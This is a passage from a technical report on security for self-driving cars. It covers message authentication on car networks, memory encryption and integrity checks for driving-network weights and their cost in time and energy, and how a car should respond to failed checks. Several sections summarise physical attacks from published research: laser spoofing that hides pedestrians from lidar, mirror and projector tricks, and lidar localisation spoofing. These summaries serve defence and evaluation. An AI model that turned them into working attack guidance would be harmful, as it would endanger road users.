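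The test used a physical CAN FD bus, although the sender and receiver shared one circuit board. A separate adapter without the key recorded ten commands requesting 75 percent torque during a simulated motorway drive, then replayed them while the simulated car was braking in a city. An unprotected receiver acted on all ten, while the protected receiver rejected them and accepted all 32,978 genuine commands.

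In simulation, the cryptography added about 1.3 microseconds per message. The added message length matters more, because a protected message occupies the bus for about 386 microseconds, compared with 154 for an unprotected command. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3 millimetres in the extra time, but the bus can carry fewer than half as many commands.

A restart can cause a much longer delay. The receiver must keep its counter when the power goes off, or old messages would become valid again. Saving every value would wear out the flash memory, so about every 1,024 messages the circuit saves a value ahead of the current count, and it resumes from that value after a restart. If only the receiver restarts, it may reject up to 1,536 genuine messages, or about 15 seconds of commands sent every 10 milliseconds. Saving every 16 messages would reduce the loss to a quarter of a second but wear out the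 memory faster.

The counter also shows only the order of messages, not their age. If an attacker delays every message by one second but keeps them in order, every tag is still valid, but a car travelling at 50 km/h reacts to data captured 14 metres back. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha say that applications with deadlines need a separate timing check. For cameras, DriveOS 7.0 has one that detects frozen and delayed frames.

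### MACsec on Ethernet links

Newer cars increasingly connect their computers and sensors by Ethernet, whose frames have room for full-length authentication tags. MACsec adds a tag to every frame on an Ethernet link and can also encrypt the frame. Wiemer and Wagner, who work for the suppliers Bosch and ETAS, describe the version for cars. The factory gives both ends of each link a long-lived key, which they keep in their security modules. Each time the car starts, the two ends prove they hold this key and set up a short-lived one for the drive. From then on, they drop any frame without a valid tag.

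A device that a thief plugs into the wiring has no key, so the car ignores its messages. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) concludes that an intruder who tampers with a protected network cannot control the car without knowing the keys. CANsec is a scheme similar to MACsec for CAN XL, the next version of CAN.

These links have stricter speed requirements. Allen, Bowden and colleagues (2023) report in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on authentication for car Ethernet, that some vehicle traffic must arrive within 0.1 milliseconds and some needs over 100 megabits a second. MACsec can process frames as fast as the link delivers them. Suriyanarayanan and Iacob also combine it with time-sensitive networking, a set of Ethernet standards that keep arrival times predictable.

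MACsec protects one link at a time. A controller between a sensor and the driving computer checks each frame on arrival and computes a new tag for the next link, so an intruder who takes over the controller can alter everything that passes through it. MIPI's tags remain valid from the camera to the SoC. SecOC also works end to end, but Wiemer and Wagner say the work of configuring it grows with every protected signal and is nearing the limit of what carmakers can do by hand.

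MACsec keys installed at the factory last as long as the control unit that holds them. Replacing a key requires a workshop visit or reinstalling the unit's software, and the current car standard provides no way to revoke one. Wiemer and Wagner propose that the car's central computer manage the keys, so that it could replace a stolen key or cut off a compromised unit.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a lidar

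Authentication starts only after a sensor has turned light into data. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that a physical attack can bypass authentication by acting before that conversion.

A lidar measures distances by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a study by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented in February 2025, describes a roadside device that tracked an approaching lidar and fired laser pulses into it from up to 110 metres away. In tests on a private road, a person drove a car with a lidar towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, making four runs at each of six speeds up to 60 km/h.

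During the attack at 60 km/h, the software detected the pedestrian at most 4 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the braking distance at this speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the software detected the pedestrian 76 to 100 percent of the time over the same range.

Some newer lidars authenticate their own light. They typically send pulses in pairs, vary the gap between the two, and ignore echoes with the wrong gap. The gap works like a very short tag, and an attacker can match it by chance with enough pulses. Sato and colleagues explain that a more complex code would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Their results for one such lidar at 60 km/h were mixed:

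| Distance to the pedestrian | Missed during the attack | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 m | 100% | 0% |
| 40 to 50 m | 100% | 30% |
| 30 to 40 m | 87% | 47% |
| 20 to 30 m | 50% | 51% |

In the last 10 metres before the braking distance, the attack apparently made no difference, because the software missed the pedestrian half the time even without it. But a car that had detected the pedestrian at 50 metres could have started braking much earlier, so the attack would still have delayed braking.

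The researchers also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres from an inflatable model car, but during the attack it drove into the model at 5 km/h. In another test, a false wall made it stop from 15 km/h. These experiments show the whole chain from laser to collision, but only at low speed and with an older lidar. Sato and colleagues say that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures.

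### Genuine signals from a misleading scene

Even perfect authentication of laser pulses would not prevent attacks that use mirrors, because the lidar receives its own pulses back, with the right gaps between them, after they have taken a different path from the one it assumes. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows in controlled physical experiments that mirror-like surfaces can make objects appear or disappear in a lidar's data. It also shows that this could make Autoware drive dangerously.

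A camera does not send out light of its own, so it cannot check what it receives against a signal it sent. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes earlier work by Nassi and colleagues, who fooled driver-assistance systems with projected images of pedestrians and road signs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes a similar test with false lane lines projected onto the road. The screen that Sun and colleagues mounted on the back of a car is another example of an image used to deceive a camera. In all of these cases, a camera with MIPI's protection would have put a valid tag on the images it captured.

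Satellite navigation has a related weakness. Europe's Galileo satellites sign the navigation data they broadcast, but a receiver calculates its position from the time the signals take to arrive. An attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals with small delays can shift the calculated position while every signature remains valid.

### Checking one sensor against another

Many self-driving cars find their position by matching lidar data to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) pulled a moving vehicle off its planned path by disturbing that data, and succeeded against three common matching methods. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues made the attack work in cities and indoors, where it had often failed. They then checked the lidar against the sensors that measure the car's acceleration and turning, which lasers and mirrors don't affect.

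Their defence compares the motion in the lidar data with dead reckoning, an estimate from inertial sensors. If the lidar data shows the car sliding a metre to the left but the inertial sensors have measured no sideways movement, the car should not rely on the lidar. The researchers report that this detected the attacks accurately and reduced the position error. But dead reckoning becomes less accurate over time, so a slower attack might stay within its margin of error.

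Inertial sensors can't confirm whether a pedestrian is on the road. A camera and a lidar can check each other, but the car needs a rule for when they disagree:

| Rule | To make the car brake for nothing | To hide a real pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports a pedestrian | Fool one sensor | Fool both |
| Brake only if both do | Fool both | Fool one sensor |

The first rule is safer for pedestrians, but it lets anyone with a projector stop the car. With radar as a third sensor and a majority vote, an attacker has to fool two sensors, whether to fake an obstacle or to hide one. Real systems usually combine the data in more complicated ways and may give one sensor more weight than the others. *SoK* (2025), an overview of sensor attacks, describes how hiding an object from a lidar can cause a collision when the lidar dominates the combined result and the attack continues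 at close range.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested what happens when the camera and lidar receive the same false information. They inserted matching images and lidar points of a false car or pedestrian into 400 recorded street scenes. The detection software reported the false object in 342 scenes (85.5 percent), detecting 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians.

This experiment did not deceive any physical sensors. On a road, an attacker would have to align both deceptions within tens of milliseconds while the car was moving. The detection network, PointPillars, was originally designed for lidar data alone, so the false lidar points may account for most of the attack's success. The result is therefore weaker evidence about cross-checking than the success rate suggests.

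The laser attack that hides objects leaves a distinctive random pattern in the lidar data. Sato and colleagues expect software to detect this pattern easily, and they suggest that the car slow down when it appears, but they did not test this defence. They say other types of sensor help but are far from sufficient, partly because researchers have also found ways to fool cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors.

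### Authentic inputs and true inputs

The first premise of the safety argument is that a car drives as tested only if its code, weights and inputs are as tested. An input is authentic if the car's own sensor produced it and nobody changed it afterwards, and true if it represents the road correctly. A camera that films a projected lane line produces an authentic frame with false content. The car may also reject an accurate picture from an unofficial replacement camera because the camera has no valid key.

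Cryptography can establish only that data is authentic, but this still limits what attackers can do. If messages are not authenticated, an intruder who reaches the internal networks of many cars could send them all false frames or brake commands at once. Authentication forces an intruder without the keys to deceive the sensors from outside, usually by getting close to each car. The safety argument also depends on the inputs being true, and therefore on how well the car compares its sensors and what it does when they disagree.

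## What protection costs in time, silicon and energy

A car keeps moving while its computer checks weights and camera frames. The fourth premise of the safety argument is that this delay does less harm than the protection prevents. DRAM is the hardest part to protect with little overhead, because a driving computer can move more than 200 GB through it every second. Most of the overhead comes from reading the extra data needed to detect changes, and much less comes from encryption.

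### Extra traffic on the memory wires

An 8-byte MAC for every 64-byte block adds 12.5 percent to memory traffic, while one for every 512 bytes adds 1.6 percent. Storing the MACs for the 31.6 GB that Alpamayo 1.5 needs would take about 4 GB of memory with 64-byte blocks, or 0.5 GB with 512-byte blocks.

Detecting replayed data adds more. Intel's early SGX enclaves gave each 64-byte block a 7-byte version number and protected these numbers with a hash tree. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, explain that eight version numbers and a short MAC fit into one 64-byte line of memory. A chip that reads eight blocks in order therefore reads one line of MACs and one line of version numbers as well. Each higher level of the tree adds an eighth as much as the level below:

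1/8 + 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … ≈ 26.8 percent

Simulations of such protection give 28 to 30 percent. The difference probably comes from writes, which must also update the tree, and from lines the chip must fetch twice because its cache is small.

### Enough encryption circuits

Encrypted data is as long as the original, so encryption by itself adds no traffic. But the chip needs enough AES engines to keep up with its memory. A fast AES engine handles 16 bytes per clock cycle, or 16 GB a second at 1 GHz. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Orin Development Platform* (2025) lists a memory bandwidth of up to 200 GB a second for Orin, the generation before Thor. Orin would therefore need 13 engines (200/16 = 12.5, rounded up). Thor, at 273 GB a second, would need 18.

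With too few encryption engines, a chip has to wait for the network's weights. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) describes a GPU with one engine in each memory controller. The engines averaged about 8 GB a second each, or 48 GB a second in total. The memory could deliver far more than that, so the GPU slowed down significantly.

Xuan and colleagues list three ways to build an AES engine. The last column of the table multiplies their figures to show how much circuitry each design needs to handle 16 bytes per cycle:

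| Design | Cycles per 16 bytes | Logic gates | Energy per 16 bytes | Gates needed for 16 bytes per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 1 | 78,800 | 165 picojoules | 78,800 |
| Parallel | 11 | 9,200 | 195 picojoules | 101,200 |
| Serial | 336 | 3,000 | 768 picojoules | 1,008,000 |

A driving computer needs so many engines that the pipelined design takes up less silicon and uses less energy than the parallel design. Xuan and colleagues prefer the parallel design because a single engine is small, which makes sense for a small accelerator with slow memory. Thirteen pipelined engines have about a million gates, on a chip with billions of transistors. At 200 GB a second, they would use about 2 watts, or 1 percent of the 200 watts that NVIDIA lists for its Orin developer kit.

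Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) reach a similar estimate in *GuardNN* for Google's first TPU, a data-centre accelerator. They calculate that 344 very small AES engines could match its memory bandwidth, adding 0.3 percent to the chip's area and 1.8 percent to its power.

### A shortcut that may leak data

Xuan and colleagues propose a way to avoid most of this circuitry. In counter mode, the chip needs four 16-byte pads for a 64-byte block. It can't simply reuse one pad for all four, because many numbers in a neural network are zero. An attacker could guess that the most common ciphertext in a block stands for zeros, work out the pad from it, and decrypt the rest.

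The design computes one shared pad per block and XORs it with different combinations of round keys, which AES already derives from its main key. One engine can then produce many pads, so the design's estimated area and power stay almost constant as bandwidth grows.

The pads are different, but they are not independent. Suppose the two round-key combinations are 0011 and 0101:

| | Shared pad | First pad | Second pad | First XOR second |
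|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 1010 | 1001 | 1111 | 0110 |
| Block B | 0111 | 0100 | 0010 | 0110 |

The shared pad cancels out in the last column, so the result is the same for every block that uses these two combinations. An attacker who knows what block A contains can compute 0110 and use it to find the XOR of the two pieces of data in block B. Picking the combinations at random for each block would not help much, because AES with a 128-bit key offers only 1,024 of them here. The address and version number in the shared pad cancel out too, so they do not prevent such patterns, although Xuan and colleagues argue that they do. Sharing the pad saves only about 2 watts and a tiny part of the chip, so a carmaker should probably prefer separate engines.

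### A comparison of five designs

In February 2026 Xuan and colleagues compared their design with two older kinds of protection. SGX-style protection stores MACs, version numbers and a hash tree in DRAM. MGX, the later name of Hua and colleagues' MgX design, stores only the MACs there. Xuan's team simulated a server accelerator modelled on Google's first TPU and an edge accelerator modelled on a Samsung phone chip, and ran 13 networks on each, including two object detectors.

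| Protection | Slowdown, server | Slowdown, edge | Extra memory energy, server | Extra memory energy, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 21.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| SGX-style, 512-byte blocks | 8.5% | 5.8% | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 11.0% | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| MGX, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 2.9% | 8.9% | 9.9% |
| Xuan and colleagues' design | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Under 1.6% | Under 1.6% |

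*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports a slowdown of less than 1 percent for its own design. The design added 0.12 percent to memory traffic on the server accelerator and 0.03 percent on the edge accelerator.

With 512-byte blocks, MGX's MACs need only 1.6 percent more traffic, but the memory used about 9 percent more energy. This is partly because the chip has to read a whole block to check it, even if it needs only part of the data.

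The energy figures cover only the memory. In *SILK*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume that ordinary DDR memory uses 20.3 picojoules to move one bit. At that rate, moving 16 bytes takes about 2,600 picojoules, or 16 times as much energy as encrypting them with a pipelined engine. Thor's memory would draw 44 watts at full speed, and SGX-style protection with small blocks would add about 14 watts. Both figures would be lower in practice because Thor's LPDDR memory needs less energy per bit. Even an extra 14 watts would hardly affect an electric car's range, since driving at motorway speed takes more than 10,000 watts, but the computer would have to get rid of the extra heat.

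### Computing version numbers on the chip

An ordinary processor has to store version numbers because it cannot predict how often a program will write to each address. A neural accelerator follows a fixed schedule. For each layer, it reads the inputs and weights, calculates the outputs, and writes them to DRAM. MGX calculates the version numbers from this schedule as needed.

For the weights, the version number is a counter that goes up only when the car loads a new network. For the outputs of a layer, it combines the number of the input with the number of the layer:

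version = input number ‖ layer number

When the network processes frame 1,000, layer 3 writes its outputs with the version number 1000‖3. When layer 4 reads them, the chip works out that number from the frame and layer instead of looking it up. For the next frame, layer 3 writes to the same addresses with the version number 1001‖3. If an attacker then puts back the old data, the chip checks its MAC using the new version number, and the check fails. The version numbers never leave the chip, so they need no hash tree.

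Hua and colleagues use 64 bits for each version number. If 8 of those bits are used for the layer, the chip can process 2⁵⁶ inputs before it needs a new key. At 300 camera frames a second, processing that many inputs would take more than seven million years.

Some accelerators write the same outputs several times because they add up partial results. Suppose a layer has three pieces of output and two input channels. The chip writes all three pieces after processing the first channel and again after the second, so the version numbers run 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2022) found in *Seculator* that three numbers can describe all the common patterns: how many times each version number repeats, how high the numbers go, and how many times the sequence starts again. A circuit that generates the sequence took up about 1 percent as much area as an AES engine.

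### One MAC for a whole layer

Once the version numbers are gone, MACs cause most of the remaining traffic. Seculator, later renamed Securator, removes them from DRAM by keeping one combined MAC per layer on the chip. As a layer writes its outputs, the chip computes a MAC for each block and XORs it into a running total. When the next layer reads the blocks, the chip computes a second total, which must match the first.

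For example, suppose three blocks have the MACs 0101, 1001 and 0010. Their XOR is 1110. The next layer can read the blocks in any order and get the same result. If an attacker has changed one of the blocks, the result will almost certainly be different. The check requires the next layer to read every block at least once, which it normally does anyway.

Being able to read the blocks in any order creates a weakness if each MAC depends only on the block's contents. An attacker can swap the first and third blocks without changing the total of 1110. In a layer that records where objects are, the swap could make a pedestrian on the road appear to be on the pavement. If the encryption depends on the address, the swapped blocks decrypt to noise instead, but a total computed from the ciphertext would still be the same.

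The repair is to include the block's position in its MAC:

t = MAC(K, block ‖ address ‖ version ‖ layer number ‖ block number)

Moving a block from position 1 to position 3 now changes its MAC, so the totals no longer match. Xuan and colleagues present this as a defence that simple XOR schemes lack. Shrivastava and Sarangi's formula already included the layer, version and block numbers, so their design does not have this weakness.

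Xuan and colleagues also describe a mismatch between layers that could cause false alarms. One layer may write its outputs in pieces 6 numbers wide while the next reads them in pieces 4 wide. If the chip computes one MAC per piece, the totals differ even when nobody has tampered with the data. Their design instead uses the largest block that divides evenly into both pieces, here 2 numbers wide. It finds these block sizes before the car drives, because the network's structure is fixed.

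When one combined MAC covers a whole layer, the chip computes with the data before it can check it. Xuan and colleagues also describe a single MAC for all the weights in a network, which needs almost no storage but can't be checked until the end of the inference.

### Why the published overheads disagree

Hua and colleagues reported in 2020 that MgX slowed networks down by less than 1 percent, whereas Xuan and colleagues found a slowdown of 10.9 percent for MGX with 64-byte blocks. The results differ mainly because of block size. The 2020 design used one 8-byte MAC for every 1,024 bytes, which adds 0.8 percent to the traffic, and in simulation, traffic during inference rose by that amount on average. The slowdown was smaller than the increase in traffic because some layers spend more time calculating than waiting for memory, and because the chip can write data in the background. Xuan and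 colleagues' version with 64-byte blocks leaves out one of MGX's two main ideas, so the version with 512-byte blocks makes a fairer comparison.

The overhead also depends on the network. In *MGX*, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of networks and reported an average overhead of 4 percent, down from 28 percent with conventional protection. Their average is close to the 4.3 percent that Xuan and colleagues found for 512-byte blocks.

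The results for GuardNN differ even more. Its designers had each MAC cover a block the size of the accelerator's own data transfers, such as 512 bytes, and reported an average slowdown of about 1 percent in simulation, with 5 percent for one network, VGG-16. Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated GuardNN with 64-byte blocks and no cache for MACs, and found it 44 percent slower than an unprotected accelerator. They considered the larger blocks impractical because the next layer might need the data in a different order. Designers have some freedom in how they simulate a rival's work, so a carmaker should test a design with its own network.

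Protection may slow a driving network that contains a large language model more than any of these averages suggest. The chip spends most of its time reading weights, so there is little calculation time in which to hide extra memory traffic. Thor takes 59 milliseconds to read the language part of Alpamayo 1.5, and it does so once for each word fragment, so ten fragments require 590 milliseconds of reading. If the delay grows in proportion to the traffic, SGX-style protection would add about 177 milliseconds, small MACs 74, and 512-byte MACs 9. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), the car would travel an extra 5.3 metres, 2.2 metres or 28 centimetres, respectively.

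### Hiding the checks inside the weights

SILK, which Qi and colleagues published in August 2026, avoids most of the MAC traffic by hiding checks in the weights. Many language models use 4-bit weights, and changing the lowest bit of one changes its value only slightly. SILK takes 512 weights at a time and flips a few of their lowest bits so that all 512 lowest bits together satisfy a secret 36-bit check. It chooses the flips that do the least damage and adjusts other weights to compensate. It also covers each 8 KB of weights with a conventional 16-byte tag, which adds 0.2 percent to the traffic.

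In a detailed hardware simulation, SILK added 0.41 percent to the time needed to read all the weights of a small language model, compared with 1.95 percent for a similar design with separate MACs. But the checking circuits and their memory took up a quarter as much area as the accelerator they protected. That accelerator had only a 32-by-32 grid of multipliers, so the ratio should be lower on a large chip.

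SILK makes the network slightly less accurate. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by less than 0.4 percent on average. Qi and colleagues did not test it on a driving network, and a carmaker would have to repeat its safety tests with the changed weights. SILK also doesn't keep the weights secret, so the carmaker would have to combine it with encryption.

### Encryption without integrity

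NVIDIA's encryption for Thor uses AES-XTS without MACs or version numbers, so it adds no memory traffic. NVIDIA acknowledges that decryption slows each read but, without publishing measurements, calls the delay low and "unlikely to affect DRAM performance".

The claim is plausible. With AES-XTS, the chip can begin decrypting only when the data arrives. If decryption takes 11 cycles at 1 GHz, each read takes 11 billionths of a second longer. A GPU requests weights well before using them, so the data still arrives at the same rate. Even if the network had to wait for 1,000 reads one after another, decryption would add 11 millionths of a second. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels a third of a millimetre in that time.

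Hua and colleagues built a version of GuardNN without integrity protection on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and ran four image-recognition networks on it. Encryption slowed the networks by 0.2 to 3.1 percent. Most of the delay came from having too few AES engines, and adding a fourth cut the maximum slowdown from 3.1 to 1.9 percent. The FPGA ran at only 200 MHz, and each engine used 8.2 percent as much of the main type of logic as the whole accelerator did. That share would be much smaller on a purpose-built chip.

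This result supports NVIDIA's statement, but it comes from a different, much slower chip. A carmaker could measure the effect directly on a Jetson Thor board, since the start-up settings allow the manufacturer to turn the encryption off.

### From milliseconds to metres

Suppose a driving network needs 50 milliseconds per decision and the car travels at 30 metres a second. The table applies the slowdowns from Xuan and colleagues' server accelerator and the largest one from the GuardNN prototype:

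| Protection | Added time | Added distance |
|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, 64-byte blocks | 11 ms | 0.33 m |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | 5.5 ms | 0.16 m |
| SGX-style, 512-byte blocks | 4.2 ms | 0.13 m |
| MGX, 512-byte blocks | 2.1 ms | 0.06 m |
| Xuan and colleagues' design | Under 0.5 ms | Under 0.02 m |
| Encryption only, GuardNN prototype | 1.6 ms | 0.05 m |

A third of a metre is little compared with the 56 metres that a car needs to stop from this speed if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. But suppose the car would have stopped just short of a pedestrian. If it begins to brake a distance d later, it reaches the pedestrian at a speed of

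v = √(2 × 8 × d)

This is 2.3 metres a second, or about 8 km/h, for d = 0.33 metres and under 4 km/h for d = 0.06 metres, though such close calls are rare.

### Average and worst-case delay

Protection can cause a delay much larger than the average slowdown if the car runs its programs on a fixed timetable. NVIDIA's software for Orin includes a scheduler that plans tasks in advance and doesn't interrupt them once they have started. Suppose the timetable gives the driving network 60 milliseconds. With MGX and 512-byte blocks, a network that normally takes 50 milliseconds finishes in about 52. The added delay has no effect because the next program would not have used the result any earlier. With SGX-style protection and small blocks, the network takes 61 milliseconds and misses its slot every time. If the braking software then has to wait for the next slot, 60 milliseconds later, the car travels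 another 1.8 metres.

Engineers therefore have to plan for the slowest decision. None of these studies measured the longest delay of a complete driving system, but SILK's overhead was 0.41 percent for the whole model and 2.4 percent for the slowest of ten pieces of work, so the worst case can be well above the average.

Large segments reduce the average delay but can increase the delay of a single read. If the chip needs a few bytes from an 8 KB segment with one tag, it has to read and check the whole segment first. This hardly matters for weights, which the chip reads in order, but it matters more for a table that contains the address of the next read, because the chip can't request that data until it has checked the table. In Qi and colleagues' model, such lookups added about 6 percentage points to the running time with 8 KB segments and 0.4 points with SILK's smaller units.

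The speed of SGX-style protection is also harder to predict because it depends on what is in the cache. If a version number is missing from the cache, the chip may also have to fetch several levels of the hash tree. MGX computes its version numbers the same way every time, so its extra traffic is nearly the same for every frame. For a car, that regularity may matter as much as MGX's lower average overhead.

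### Checking signatures at start-up

Secure boot adds its delay while the car is parked. If the car also hashes its AI model's weights at start-up, that step takes the longest. Reading 16 GB of weights from flash storage at 2 GB a second takes 8 seconds. A circuit that hashes at the same speed can work while the data arrives and adds almost no delay, but one that hashes at 1 GB a second doubles the wait. Alternatively, the car can use a hash tree to check each block as it reads it.

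GuardNN's prototype needed 23 milliseconds to agree on keys before it could receive an encrypted network, and then 2 to 43 milliseconds to decrypt the weights and encrypt them again for its memory. VGG, the slowest of these small networks to load, has about 138 million weights. At the same speed, Alpamayo's eight billion weights, at 8 bits each, would take about two and a half seconds.

Post-quantum signatures are larger than those most cars use today, but even a very slow processor can check one in a fraction of a second. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) measured ML-DSA on a small microcontroller running at 125 MHz:

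| Security level | Checking a signature | Making one, on average | Making one, slowest 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 | 44 ms | 159 ms | 489 ms or more |
| ML-DSA-65 | 72 ms | 257 ms | 953 ms or more |
| ML-DSA-87 | 120 ms | 355 ms | 1,125 ms or more |

Checking a signature took nearly the same time in every run. Ten checks at the highest security level would add 1.2 seconds on this microcontroller, and much less on the faster processors in a driving computer. Signing time is unpredictable because ML-DSA discards unsuitable results and tries again. A car should therefore sign its attestation report before a trip rather than during braking.

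*A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) tested several post-quantum schemes for messages between vehicles. Signing and checking took several milliseconds on a laptop and four to eight times as long on the MK6C, a communications unit for such messages. This delay matters more than a delay at startup because a moving car may receive many messages every second.

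Signatures based only on hashes can also be fast to check. Checking an XMSS signature with 67 chains takes about 500 chain steps on average, which a dedicated hash circuit can probably compute in less than a millisecond. *Future of PQC on OpenTitan* describes tests on an open-source security chip of SPHINCS+, a related scheme that doesn't require the signer to track used keys. New settings intended for signing software cut the checking time by 79 percent, to nearly that of RSA. A carmaker therefore has little reason to keep RSA in its read-only start-up code for speed alone.

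## What the car does when a security check fails

Most computers should stop working when a security check fails, which engineers call failing closed. If a bank's card terminal shuts down because it detects altered software, the worst result is an annoyed customer. But if a driving computer fails closed at 110 km/h, the car is moving at 30.6 metres a second with nothing steering it. Even braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 3.8 seconds and 58 metres to stop, and something has to keep it in its lane until then.

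### How long the car has

ISO 26262, the main standard for failures of car electronics, sets a deadline called the fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. A safe design has to satisfy:

time to detect the fault + time to react ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

Suppose altered weights make a car swerve on a motorway. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.9 metres, there are 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the error accelerates the car sideways at 3 metres per second squared, the car crosses the line after

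√(2 × 0.8 / 3) = 0.73 seconds

A program that rehashes the weights once a second may be too slow for this deadline, but a chip that checks a message authentication code (MAC) whenever it reads a weight can meet it easily. A human driver usually can't take over that quickly. UN rules for automated lane keeping normally allow the driver ten seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 306 metres.

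Once the car is under control again, it has to stop. The engineering body SAE calls the goal a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish its trip. The hard shoulder is a safer place to stop than the middle lane, but it takes longer to reach. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared takes 15 seconds and 233 metres, not counting lane changes.

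A stopped car can still block an ambulance or cause a collision. Shanghai's rules for driverless test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require a minimal-risk response. They also require the operator to send staff to an immobilized vehicle within 15 minutes, according to the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

### A bad signature at start-up

A parked car can refuse to load software if its signature is invalid without endangering other traffic. The refusal may still harm someone who needs the car to get to hospital, or who is stuck in a remote car park in winter. An attacker who cannot forge a signature can still trigger this refusal by corrupting a signed file.

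When a copy of its software fails a security check, the car should first try another copy, such as the one DriveOS can keep on a second flash chip, though the carmaker can disable that copy. NVIDIA also lets carmakers include a small Linux recovery system that can install updates, so a stranded car could repair itself by downloading good software.

Protection against old software can make a recovery copy useless. Suppose a car leaves the factory with version 3 of a start-up program in both its main and recovery storage. The carmaker later installs version 4 in the main storage only, and raises the minimum version in the fuses to 4. The car works normally until the main flash chip fails. The computer then tries the recovery copy but rejects it as too old. To avoid this, the carmaker has to update and test the recovery copy before raising the minimum.

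If the car has a steering wheel, it can also start without automated driving. This works only if the controllers for the brakes, steering and windscreen heating do not depend on the software that failed the check. A robotaxi without a steering wheel has to stay where it is.

### Altered weights at 110 km/h

A MAC mismatch shows that a block of weights has changed but not why. The cause may be a failing memory cell or an attack, and the car has to respond before anyone can find out which. The table assumes a compact driving network with 2 GB of weights, flash storage that can be read at 2 GB a second, and a computer that takes 20 seconds to restart.

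| Response | Delay | Distance at 110 km/h | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the altered weights | None | None | The car may swerve or fail to brake |
| Reload only the altered block | Under 1 ms | Under 3 cm | A bad memory cell or an attacker may change it again |
| Reload the whole network | 1 s | 31 m | The car has no new plan in the meantime |
| Restart the computer | 20 s | 611 m | The car has no new plan, and a start-up check may also fail |
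| Switch to a second computer | About 0.1 s | 3 m | The second computer may have the same fault |

Reloading the block is the best first response. If the block fails again, the computer should stop using that part of memory and hand over to a backup. It should also log both failures, because an attack could go unnoticed for months if the computer repaired every change without recording it.

DriveOS can start a reset when it detects a memory error that the error-correcting code cannot repair. A reset is reasonable if the car is parked or has a second computer ready to take over, but in a moving car with only one computer, it would be more dangerous than many of the errors that trigger it.

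Ignoring a mismatch is risky because the check doesn't show which weights changed or by how much. One 512-byte block is only about a four-millionth of the network, and most random flips do little damage, but an attacker would choose the important weights. The car could instead replace the block with zeros until a good copy arrives, which would at least prevent a weight from jumping to 16,384. The network would then differ slightly from the one the carmaker tested, although the carmaker could test it in advance with various blocks set to zero.

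The car also still has the path it planned before the fault. Alpamayo, for example, plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. A car travelling at 110 km/h and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in 6.1 seconds, so it could follow its last planned path to a standstill. A simpler system, such as radar-based emergency braking, would have to watch for anything that entered the path after the car planned it.

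### A camera that loses authentication

DriveOS drops corrupted camera messages, and the carmaker decides how the car should respond.

Electrical noise can make a frame fail its tag check, just as tampering can. Suppose each frame has 8 million pixels of 12 bits each, or 96 million bits, and the cable corrupts one bit in a trillion. About one frame in 10,400 then contains an error. At 30 frames a second, this happens about every six minutes. One wrong pixel would hardly affect a driving network's output, but a computer that checks one tag per frame has to discard the whole frame. Using a separate tag for every few rows of pixels would reduce the loss.

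A car that made an emergency stop after every bad frame would be impractical. If it waits for three bad frames in a row, each camera causes a false alarm about once in 1,200 years of driving. A million cars with ten cameras each, driving an hour a day, would then have about one false alarm a day. Waiting for a fourth bad frame reduces this to about one in 30 years across the whole fleet and delays the response to a real attack by only 33 milliseconds. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a loose connector can spoil many frames in a row, so real cars would have more false alarms.

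After losing a camera, the car can slow down and rely on its other cameras, or on lidar and radar. It should not accept frames without valid tags, even though a working camera with a broken tag may seem better than no camera. If it did, an attacker who can reach the cable would only have to spoil four frames before sending false ones.

One compromise is for the car to use unauthenticated frames only as a reason for caution. It could brake for a pedestrian who appears in one, but it would never treat the road as clear because of one. An attacker would then be unable to use false frames to hide a pedestrian. They could still use them to stop the car, but anyone with access to the cable can already do that by cutting it.

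### Acting before a check is complete

Xuan and colleagues describe a single MAC for a whole network. It saves memory traffic, but its result comes only at the end of the calculation.

Suppose the 2 GB network has ten equal layers and takes 80 milliseconds per decision. The GPU reads an altered block in the third layer after 20 milliseconds:

| One MAC covers | The chip detects the change after | It has to reload | A correct decision arrives after | Distance at 110 km/h |
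|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 512-byte block | 20 ms | One block | About 80 ms | 2.4 m |
| A layer | 24 ms | 200 MB | 188 ms | 5.7 m |
| The whole network | 80 ms | 2 GB | 1,160 ms | 35 m |

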